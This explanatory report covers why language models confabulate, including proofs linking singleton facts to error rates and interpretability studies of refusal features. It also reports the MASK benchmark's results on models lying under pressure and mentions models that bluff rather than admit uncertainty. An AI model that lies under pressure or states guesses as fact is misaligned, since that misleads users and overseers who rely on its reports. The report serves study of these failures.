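# Confabulation in Language Models, and When Checking Makes Them Truthful

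## What does confabulation mean for a language model?

A language model confabulates when it fills a gap in its knowledge with a specific false statement and presents it as fact, without a plan to deceive anyone. The statement can be a wrong birthday, an invented court ruling or article, or an account of a test the model never ran. Doctors had used the word to describe the false memories of amnesic patients for about a century before AI researchers borrowed it. Much of the technical literature instead uses "hallucination", a wider label that has come to cover nearly every kind of plausible false output.

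A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text produces a sentence or an essay. The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the words that really came next become more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

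Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a person, a short program that compares each answer with a key, or a second language model working from a list of criteria. If the grader gives one point for a right date and zero for anything else, a wrong date scores the same as "I don't know".

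### Honest lying

*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* begins its history of the term with the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who described confabulation in patients with amnesia. Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after decades of heavy drinking. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old man, admitted to a London hospital in the early 2000s, who said the year was 1976. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held thirty years earlier.

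In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch calls the condition "honest lying" because the patient typically does not intend to deceive and is unaware that the story is false. Moscovitch prints an interview with HW, a patient who had widespread frontal lobe damage. HW said that he had been married for about four months, though his records showed that he had been married for more than thirty years. He also said that he had four children, the eldest of them 32, and laughed that this was not bad for four months. Asked how that could be, he explained that he and his wife had adopted them.

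The two false statements in that exchange have different origins. A theory that goes back to Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901 holds that patients invent things to cover lapses of memory, out of embarrassment or to oblige the listener. Moscovitch accepts this for the adoption story, which HW needed to reconcile four months with four grown children. The theory does not explain why HW said four months in the first place, which Moscovitch attributes to a faulty search of memory and a failure to monitor what the search brings back. The most common error among such patients is to give no answer at all, so a gap in memory is not enough to produce a confabulation. The monitoring that would hold back a false answer must also fail.

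Kopelman (1987), studying Korsakoff and Alzheimer patients, introduced the field's current distinction between provoked confabulations, which are replies to a question or test item, and spontaneous ones, which come unprompted. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) tested whether these are mild and severe forms of the same disorder. They studied 16 amnesic patients, classing as spontaneous confabulators those who had ever acted on their confabulations, and measuring provoked confabulation by the false items patients produced in a verbal learning test. Each type occurred without the other, and they concluded that the two are different disorders. A chatbot that invents a date when a user asks for one looks much more like the provoked kind, which is also the kind that is least controversial to describe as gap-filling.

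### Rival names and rival meanings

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect the usual reasons for preferring the psychiatric term "confabulation" to "hallucination", which was already in use. A hallucination is a false perception, and a language model answering a question about a dissertation perceives nothing. "Confabulation" avoids that implication, is more considerate of people with mental illness, and fits ordinary memory, since healthy people also fill in the details of a story without meaning to mislead. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, makes the point about perception for a medical readership. Sui and colleagues concede that both terms are anthropomorphic analogies and that many papers use them interchangeably.

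NIST, the US standards body, gives the loosest official definition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies "confabulation" to confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier output. This is roughly what others call hallucination. The definition suits risk managers, who have to worry about wrong output whatever its cause, but it groups together errors that need different remedies.

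*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to pick words. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong, where it "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and where its reasoning fails systematically. They also introduce a detector, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning.

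Two years later, one of the same researchers, Yarin Gal, co-authored a nearly opposite definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) takes a question the model got wrong and asks it again in about ten equivalent wordings that add no hints. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a "semantic illusion". (The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah.) If the model gets every version wrong and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. The sotorasib mistake, a textbook confabulation under the 2024 definition, is therefore a semantic illusion under the 2026 one, because the model gives the right answer on some tries.

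Both tests look for signs that the model lacks a fact, and both can be wrong. A model's answers may vary because it has half learned a fact, as with sotorasib, rather than because it lacks the fact. Answers that are wrong under every wording may come from a common error in the training data, which Farquhar and colleagues expressly exclude from their definition. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is guessing will almost certainly give the right answer at least once in ten rewordings. Read literally, the 2026 definition then counts its error as a semantic illusion. The two definitions agree on the clearest cases, where the answers are always wrong and rarely the same.

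*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent paper on the subject, opens with a plain example of this, though it never uses the word "confabulation". The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Read in the requested day-first format, its answers on three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and compare them to students' bluffs in an exam. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly calls them "shameless guesses".

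Readers need to check what a paper means by its label, whichever one it uses, before comparing its figures with another paper's. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said that their own work had done so.

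The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater would drop both "hallucination" and "confabulation". Their 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, follows Harry Frankfurt in using "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, whose teller keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that a system built to produce likely text has no concern for truth, so its output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. Both of the terms they reject suggest that something special happens when the output is false, but the same process produces true and false sentences. The word "bullshit" has caught on a little in this sense. The Decoder's *Researchers develop method to better detect LLM bullshit* offers "LLM soft bullshit" as another name for hallucination.

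They are right about the process, and their point usefully corrects the picture of a language model as a truthful machine that occasionally breaks down. But "bullshit" is not a very useful term for studying error rates, because it applies to a correct birthday as much as to an invented one and so can't be used to count the inventions. It also assumes that the model is indifferent to the truth, which post-training puts in some doubt. If a grader has rewarded right answers over wrong ones many thousands of times, the output depends on the truth to some degree, and experiments are needed to find out how much.

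*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, notes that a model that refuses two-thirds of its questions can have the same accuracy as one that fabricates answers to two-thirds. To distinguish them, the paper turns Kopelman's clinical typology into three measurements. How evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words stands in for confidence of delivery, and the amount of elaboration stands in for storytelling. To measure failed self-monitoring, the paper compares the confidence the model reports with the confidence it actually has.

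The test used only 200 answers to trivia questions, all from one model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the time and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%, which the paper divides into 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. The paper's classifications agreed well with hand labels on 50 examples (kappa 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

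The shift from refusing to inventing is striking, and judged by accuracy alone, it would count as an improvement. The borrowed labels are less convincing. Each of those answers followed a direct question, so all the false ones were provoked in the sense Schnider and colleagues used. The paper uses "spontaneous" to mean a confident and elaborate style. The results also come from one very small model, which is weak evidence for how reasoning affects models in general.

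For questions about penalties, rewards and checks, the most useful definition of a confabulation is a specific false statement produced to fill a gap in knowledge and presented as fact, without a plan to deceive. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, uses the word in a similar sense in its study of models that fabricate facts about entities they don't know. "Possibly 2001, but I'm not sure" is not a confabulation, because it isn't presented as fact. Slightly awkwardly, a lucky guess isn't one either, even though the model produces it in the same way as a false one. A model that picks birthdays at random confabulates 364 times in 365 and is right once, using the same process each time. This report uses "hallucination" only when describing a measure whose makers use that word.

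### Four wrong titles for one dissertation

Whether a false statement is a confabulation depends on what caused the model to make it, which is rarely clear from the wording. For example, a model might be asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave a thesis on learning and playing games, MIT, 2007. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. OpenAI reports that one widely used chatbot, asked the question more than once, produced three different titles, all of them false. This is pure confabulation, because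 the model has learned what computer science dissertations sound like but cannot retrieve the title of this one.

Now suppose that a popular website had listed the wrong title, that dozens of other pages had copied it, and that all of them went into the training data. A model trained on those pages would give the same wrong title every time, however the question was worded. It would have a learned misconception rather than a gap in its knowledge.

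Suppose a model gives the correct title of a person's dissertation whenever anyone asks directly. A company then asks it to write that person's speaker biography for a robotics conference and make them look like a lifelong roboticist, so the model gives the dissertation a false title about robots. This is a lie, because the false title serves to make readers believe something that the model's direct answers contradict.

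The last case is a slip. The model might drop a word when copying a title from a title page in the conversation, or it might usually get the title right but on one run give the name of a different paper by the same author. Kalai and colleagues report a related failure, in which the model had the information but used an unreliable procedure. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while another DeepSeek model that spelled the word out letter by letter correctly answered 1.

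A model could produce the same words in all four cases. Telling them apart takes further evidence: whether the answer changes when the question is repeated, what the model answers when nobody is pressing it, and what its training data contained. A reader who sees only one wrong title has none of this evidence.

### Truthful and honest

A statement is truthful if it is true. A speaker is honest if they assert what they believe, whether or not they are right. The robotics biography is neither truthful nor honest. The learned misconception is untruthful but honest, since the model repeats what it has consistently absorbed. A statement can also be truthful but dishonest, as when someone who believes a wrong title tries to lie and gives the right one by accident.

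*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. Ren and colleagues argue that many benchmarks described as measuring honesty in fact measure knowledge, so a better-informed model looks more honest. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, *B*. Let *S* be the statement made under pressure and *T* the truth. The model is accurate when *B* = *T*, and it lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends its audience to accept *S*.

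"Belief" here means only a stable answer in the absence of pressure, a definition that sensibly avoids the unsettled debate about whether models believe anything. The evidence for intent is weaker, because Ren and colleagues wrote intent into the scenarios and did not check for it case by case. But when they followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure, its reports of having lied agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time.

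Their results show how far honesty and accuracy can diverge. Among ten prominent models, the share of lies under pressure ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, more training computation was associated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before and have long since been replaced, so the figures are no guide to current models, though the method is less dated.

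MASK does not count confabulation as lying. When a model's answers to neutral prompts disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie. If the model happens to invent the same dissertation title each time, that title counts as its belief, and repeating it under pressure counts as honest. A model could therefore invent every dissertation title anyone asked it for and still get a perfect honesty score. Because MASK was designed to measure lying, a good score is not evidence that a model refrains from making things up.

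A confabulation is not a lie, because the model holds no contrary belief, but calling it fully honest seems too generous. When a model flatly states a title, with a year and a university, it implies confidence that nothing supports. The comparison with HW is weakest here, because HW believed his own answer. He granted that his story was a little strange, but when the interviewer asked whether he really believed he had been married for four months, he said yes. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations carry usable signals of whether its answer is likely to be correct. To the extent that a model has such a signal and leaves it out of its answer, it is more like a student bluffing on an exam than an amnesic patient. The missing property is calibration, the agreement between the confidence a speaker states or implies and how often the speaker is right.

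### What "verified" can mean

People often say that a model's output is dependable because somebody checks it. Checking can work in quite different ways, and one product may use several at once.

A filtering check removes or corrects errors after the model answers, without changing the model itself. It works whether or not the model predicted a check. For example, software can look up each dissertation title in a library catalogue and delete the ones it cannot find. The refusal system that Farquhar and colleagues tested, which withholds answers to the questions most likely to produce confabulations, is also a filtering check.

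A training check changes the model's weights based on its results. During reinforcement learning, a grader compares thousands of titles the model has produced with the catalogue and rewards the correct ones. The effects, good or bad, persist when the model later answers a user and nobody looks anything up.

An announced check is one the model is told about before it answers, such as by a warning in the prompt that a librarian will look up every title. The warning can change the answer even if the librarian never looks up any of them.

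## Why do models make things up instead of saying they do not know?

A pretrained model makes things up because it imitates text, and text that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date. A model that has never seen his birth date still learns that a date belongs there. Post-training can teach the model to decline to answer instead, but only to the extent that something inside the model distinguishes dates it has learned from dates it would be inventing. Models do have such signals, but the signals are imperfect and models do not always act on them.

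The claim about pretraining has a mathematical proof. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model that predicts text well must state certain kinds of falsehood at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They assumed error-free training data, so the model could not have copied these falsehoods from it. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues derived the result from a more general comparison between producing statements and checking them, and extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

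### Writing is at least as hard as checking

A set of plausible statements about birthdays can be divided into valid statements, V, and errors, E. A language model spreads probability over the whole set, and its error rate, *err*, is the total probability it puts on E.

Now imagine a quiz in which half the statements come from the error-free training text and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to mark each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this quiz without further training. It marks a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let *q* be the share of the quiz it gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

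*err* ≥ 2*q* − |V|/|E| − δ

The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's output made up of statements it would mark valid with the share of real text made up of those same statements.

Both kinds of mistake on the quiz turn into roughly twice as many falsehoods in the output. If the model marks a false statement valid, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, which is over twice as much. If the model marks some true statements invalid, and they make up a share *m* of real text, they fill *m*/2 of the quiz. The model's output must contain about the same share of low-probability material as real text does, which is *m*, give or take δ. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at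 most 1/|E|. False statements must fill the rest.

This is useful because researchers have decades of theory about when classification fails. Spelling follows patterns, so a decent model can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and pretrained models rarely misspell. But nothing about a person's name indicates whether they were born on 3 July or 15 June. If the training data never mention someone's birthday, the model can do no better than a coin toss on that part of the quiz. Then *q* is close to one half, and nearly everything the model states about that birthday is false.

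### A worked example

To turn this into an error rate, we need to know what share of the birthdays that come up are missing from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next example will be new, called the "missing mass", as the share of existing examples that occur exactly once.

If one statement is taken out of the collection at random and it is about a person who appears only once, the remaining statements never mention that person, so the statement looks new. The chance of this is exactly the share of statements about people who appear only once. A fresh statement from the same source has almost the same chance of being about someone the collection does not mention.

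Suppose a training set contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, giving a singleton rate of 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For each of these people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so a model that gives dates as often as its training text does will be wrong about 19.9% of the time.

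The theorem in the *Nature* paper makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

*err* ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question and *N* is the number of training examples. Putting in 364 and 100 million gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. A companion result guarantees that some training method with δ = 0 would make errors no more than 20.1% of the time, so in this setting the singleton rate comes close to fixing the error rate. The size of the training set matters, though. With only 10,000 statements, the term with the square root comes to 0.90 by itself, and the bound is empty.

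The bound is also uninformative for widely repeated facts, but here because the singleton rate is about zero. Almost no country's capital appears only once in the training data, so nothing forces the model to make errors about capitals, and models do rarely get them wrong.

Adding plenty of "I don't know" answers to the training text doesn't help much, and the theorem already allows for them. Suppose that writers asked about little-known people give a date nine times in ten and decline once. A model that matches its training text will do the same for people it has never read about, inventing a date nine times in ten. Writers decline when they don't know the date, which is unrelated to which dates the model lacks.

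### What the argument assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the training text contains. They expect real error rates to be higher where these assumptions fail.

Other assumptions limit how far the result reaches. The facts must be arbitrary and independent of one another. In the original version, unseen statements must also be about equally likely to be true, and no unseen statement can be far more probable than the average. *Innovation* (2026) examines what happens without the condition on probabilities: the correction term grows with the size of the corpus until the bound proves nothing at all. The theorem is therefore strongest for things like birthdays and lunches. (Kalai and Vempala's example is a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant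 last Tuesday. If half of such reports appear only once, a well-fitted model should invent about half of the ones it generates.)

The argument explains invented books and articles much less well. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a title usually appears on a personal page, in a catalogue and in other people's references, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent references, yet models have notoriously done so. The argument has the same weakness with the dissertation titles that three chatbots made up for Adam Kalai, if the real title appears on several pages, as seems likely.

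Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to a poor model instead of missing data. A neural network stores a very large number of facts in its weights and retrieves them less reliably than a database would. The way a model represents text can also cause errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, perhaps partly because it receives the word as chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. An older kind of model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, shows the problem more clearly. After "completely out of", it cannot tell whether the sentence began with "She lost it" or "He lost it". If the two are equally common, it will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

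Small-scale experiments support the link between one-off facts and falsehoods. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled how often each record was repeated. As the share of records that appeared once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope of one half is consistent with the bound, which subtracts δ, because δ rose along with the singleton rate. Falsehoods also increased with the singleton rate in small neural language models trained on invented biographies. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) concludes that simple statistics of the training data can be used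 to estimate the hallucination rate, provided the model is well calibrated.

### Why confabulation is not inevitable

In this theorem, a model is "calibrated" if δ is small, meaning that the statements it strongly favours are about as common in its own output as in real text. This measures how well the model imitates real text, whereas calibration ordinarily means that confidence matches accuracy.

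Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the favoured statements had too little of the total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions, and training continues until such easy gains run out. A finished product can have a larger δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it imitates human writing very poorly, so its δ is large and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

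The birthday example works the same way. A model that gives every date it has learned and says "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions has an error rate of zero, so by the bound δ must be at least 18%. This model is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, since it is confident only when it is right. Its δ is high only because it gives dates less often than people do. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* has probably misled some readers on this point, though Kalai and Vempala warn in the text that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

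Miao and Kearns tested this trade. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each to worsen the match between the model and its data. In their smallest model, T5-Small, this cut false statements by roughly 40% and left accuracy about the same. The result is less encouraging for chatbots because most chat models do not use T5-Small's design. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of chat models, repeating examples late in training made matters worse, and repeating them early cut false statements by only 8–10%.

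A separate argument that hallucinations are inevitable comes from the theory of computation and concerns functions that no computer program can compute. Journalists have taken it to mean that hallucinations "can't be stopped". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the mathematics but argues that, in practice, a model may be bound to fail on some inputs and yet fail so rarely that users need not care. This seems right, because finding someone's birthday is not an uncomputable problem, and a model can always answer "I don't know".

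Models still guess after post-training partly because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. But even if a developer wanted a model to abstain, the model would need some internal sign of which 20% of questions to decline.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

One such sign is whether the model recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this sign in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity, and many features each respond to a single recognisable thing.

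Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each feature, they measured how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features worked across all four kinds of entity. One responds to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men*, "Turquoise Submarine" and even the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

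A feature could track ignorance without causing refusals, so the researchers also changed the features directly. They asked the chat version of the 2-billion-weight model 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model refuse nearly every time, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model confabulate. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was turned up.

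Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it was trained to refuse, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to a recognition signal that was already there. The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall by weakening the components that normally carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the steering was strong, adding about twice the normal size of the model's activity at that point.

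Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, seems to refuse by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" become active whenever a user addresses the assistant, whatever the question, and features for known people and topics then suppress them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, which shuts off the refusal, and it answers "basketball". If the question is about Michael Batkin, whom the model doesn't recognise, the refusal stays on and the model replies with an apology. When researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, matches this mechanism with the one in Gemma.

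Models tend to make things up when they recognize a name but don't know the fact they are asked for. A user asked the same model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The features for a known name were active, more weakly than for Jordan but strongly enough to prevent a refusal. Once the model had started to answer, it made a sensible guess based on roughly the right field and the paper's fame. When researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. When the question was about a less famous researcher, it said it did not know, without any intervention.

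In this account, a model uses recognition of a name as a sign that it can answer the question. This usually works, because a model trained on a lot of text about someone can usually answer correctly, but it fails when the person is fairly well known and the question is fairly obscure. The titles that chatbots invented for Adam Kalai's dissertation fit this pattern, although nobody has traced the circuits that produced them. The account is also incomplete, since turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

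Later models do not reliably say they don't know when asked about unfamiliar things either. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain, which PGGB can stand for.

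Recognition also does not mean that the answer is true. According to the forum post, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering the recognition features works on that false belief just as it does on true ones. The features seem to show whether the model has an answer to retrieve, even if that answer is wrong.

### Can a model tell that it is guessing?

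A signal about the particular answer would be more discriminating than one about the name alone, and one way to get it is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights answer a question, then showed them the question with the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". If a model gives 3 July as someone's birthday and then assigns "True" a probability of 0.1, a developer has good reason to withhold the date.

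P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, and it generally improved with model size. It worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's own attempts at the question. If the model has also proposed 15 June and 1 January, for example, that is evidence that 3 July may be wrong. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. The models also tended to rate their own answers as more plausible than they were.

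Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, the probability that they will answer a question correctly. This probability is called P(IK), for "I know". To test whether the models had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's, so part of the signal was about the model itself. However, P(IK) was poorly calibrated on kinds of task it had not been trained on. These models are now four years old, and the work matters mainly because it showed that the signal exists.

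A second approach reads the model's internal activity instead of asking the model. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns from examples where the model was right and where it was wrong. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe at each layer of the network to read the activity just before the first word of the answer, then averaged the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average predicted whether six models' own answers would contain an error, with an AUROC of 71% to 81%. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than chance. An existing method that read the complete answer scored 52% to 61%.

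Guo and colleagues report much higher figures, up to 98.5%, on other tests, but in those the probe classified statements supplied in the prompt. The 71% to 81% range is the relevant one for whether a model can detect its own error before making it. That is well above chance, but a system that used this signal to decide when not to answer would withhold many correct answers and let many wrong ones through. TruthfulQA is also a slightly odd test here, because many of its wrong answers are learned misconceptions rather than inventions.

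Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe learns from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, which the model does not have when it answers, so the probe may extract information that does not influence what the model writes. To show influence, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answer changes, as Ferrando and colleagues did with names.

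### Semantic entropy

The third approach needs neither training nor access to the model's internals. Semantic entropy, the detector from Farquhar and colleagues, works because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends it to hospitals as a safety gate. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words.
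2. Group the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge which ones are equivalent. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group.
3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group, and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. It is zero if all the answers agree, and it grows as they scatter.
4. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, treat the answer as a likely confabulation.

The following illustration uses ten answers to each of four questions.

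| Question | Groups of answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 10 | 0 |
| Target of the drug sotorasib | G12C 7, G12D 3 | 0.61 |
| An unlisted birthday | 3 July 4, 15 June 3, 1 January 2, 30 September 1 | 1.28 |
| A dissertation whose wrong title is all over the web | The same wrong title 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the method flags the birthday answer but not the drug answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags both, but it also withholds an answer that is right seven times in ten. No threshold flags the wrong title, because the model repeats it as consistently as it repeats "Paris". Grouping answers by meaning makes the method practical, because comparing only their wording would count ten ways of saying "Paris" as disagreement. The method has detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual words, both in question answering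 and in longer texts.

The model has to generate several answers for every one that the user sees. As with a probe, the developer computes the signal. A single answer of "3 July" does not show the other dates that the model might have given.

### One invention leads to another

Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an invented claim becomes a premise for what follows. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false explanation. When shown those false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could recognise most of these claims as false, but had made them anyway to fit what they had already written. HW similarly invented his adoption story to fit his earlier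 answers.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers from openly available models, using a Claude model with web search to check each claim. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim made the next one more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and 1.71 in one with 8 billion. In the larger model, about 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

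Some of this could reflect subject matter, because a model with little knowledge of a topic will make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti partly allows for that by looking only at answers that mix supported and unsupported claims. He also tested whether later fabrications could be prevented. Once a fabrication had begun, his software compared the model with a stronger one and held back words on which the two disagreed unusually much or unusually little, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is good evidence that later fabrications are avoidable, but weaker evidence about their cause, because the method uses the stronger model at every step and some of that model's knowledge may have leaked into the answers.

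The paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable needs a similar caution, because it refers to how steeply a model gets worse during an answer. On one set of prompts, the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model began with about 11% of its claims unsupported and ended at roughly 28%, while the smallest model started at 63%. The larger model was far more accurate throughout, and its overall share of supported claims was twice as high.

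The more troubling result is that unsupported claims seem harder to detect when they follow another one. For four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims that immediately followed. The later claims scored 28% to 34% lower. In the 8-billion-weight model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167. This makes sense because the method measures how much repeated samples disagree. Before a model has named a university for some obscure scientist, repeated samples will name many different universities. Once Heidelberg is in the text, every new sample continues from there, so the samples agree more about what comes next.

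The detector may still work on these claims despite their lower average, because true claims at the same point in the answer may score lower too. Chakrabarti leaves a full comparison of detectors for later work. But most of the errors are in the later claims. The four models produced 2,858 first fabrications and 10,900 that followed on from them, so a detector with a threshold set for isolated questions would be tuned to the stronger signal of first fabrications, which make up only about a fifth of the total.

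## How often do current models confabulate?

Claude Fable 5.2, the Anthropic model with the best recall of facts in late 2026, gives a wrong answer to about 12% of hard factual questions when it can't look anything up. Other published figures for recent models range from about 1% to well over half. Much of that spread comes from the choice of questions, since a model is rarely wrong about famous things and often wrong about obscure ones. Some of it comes from researchers dividing the errors by different totals, which can produce both 12% and 57% from the same set of answers.

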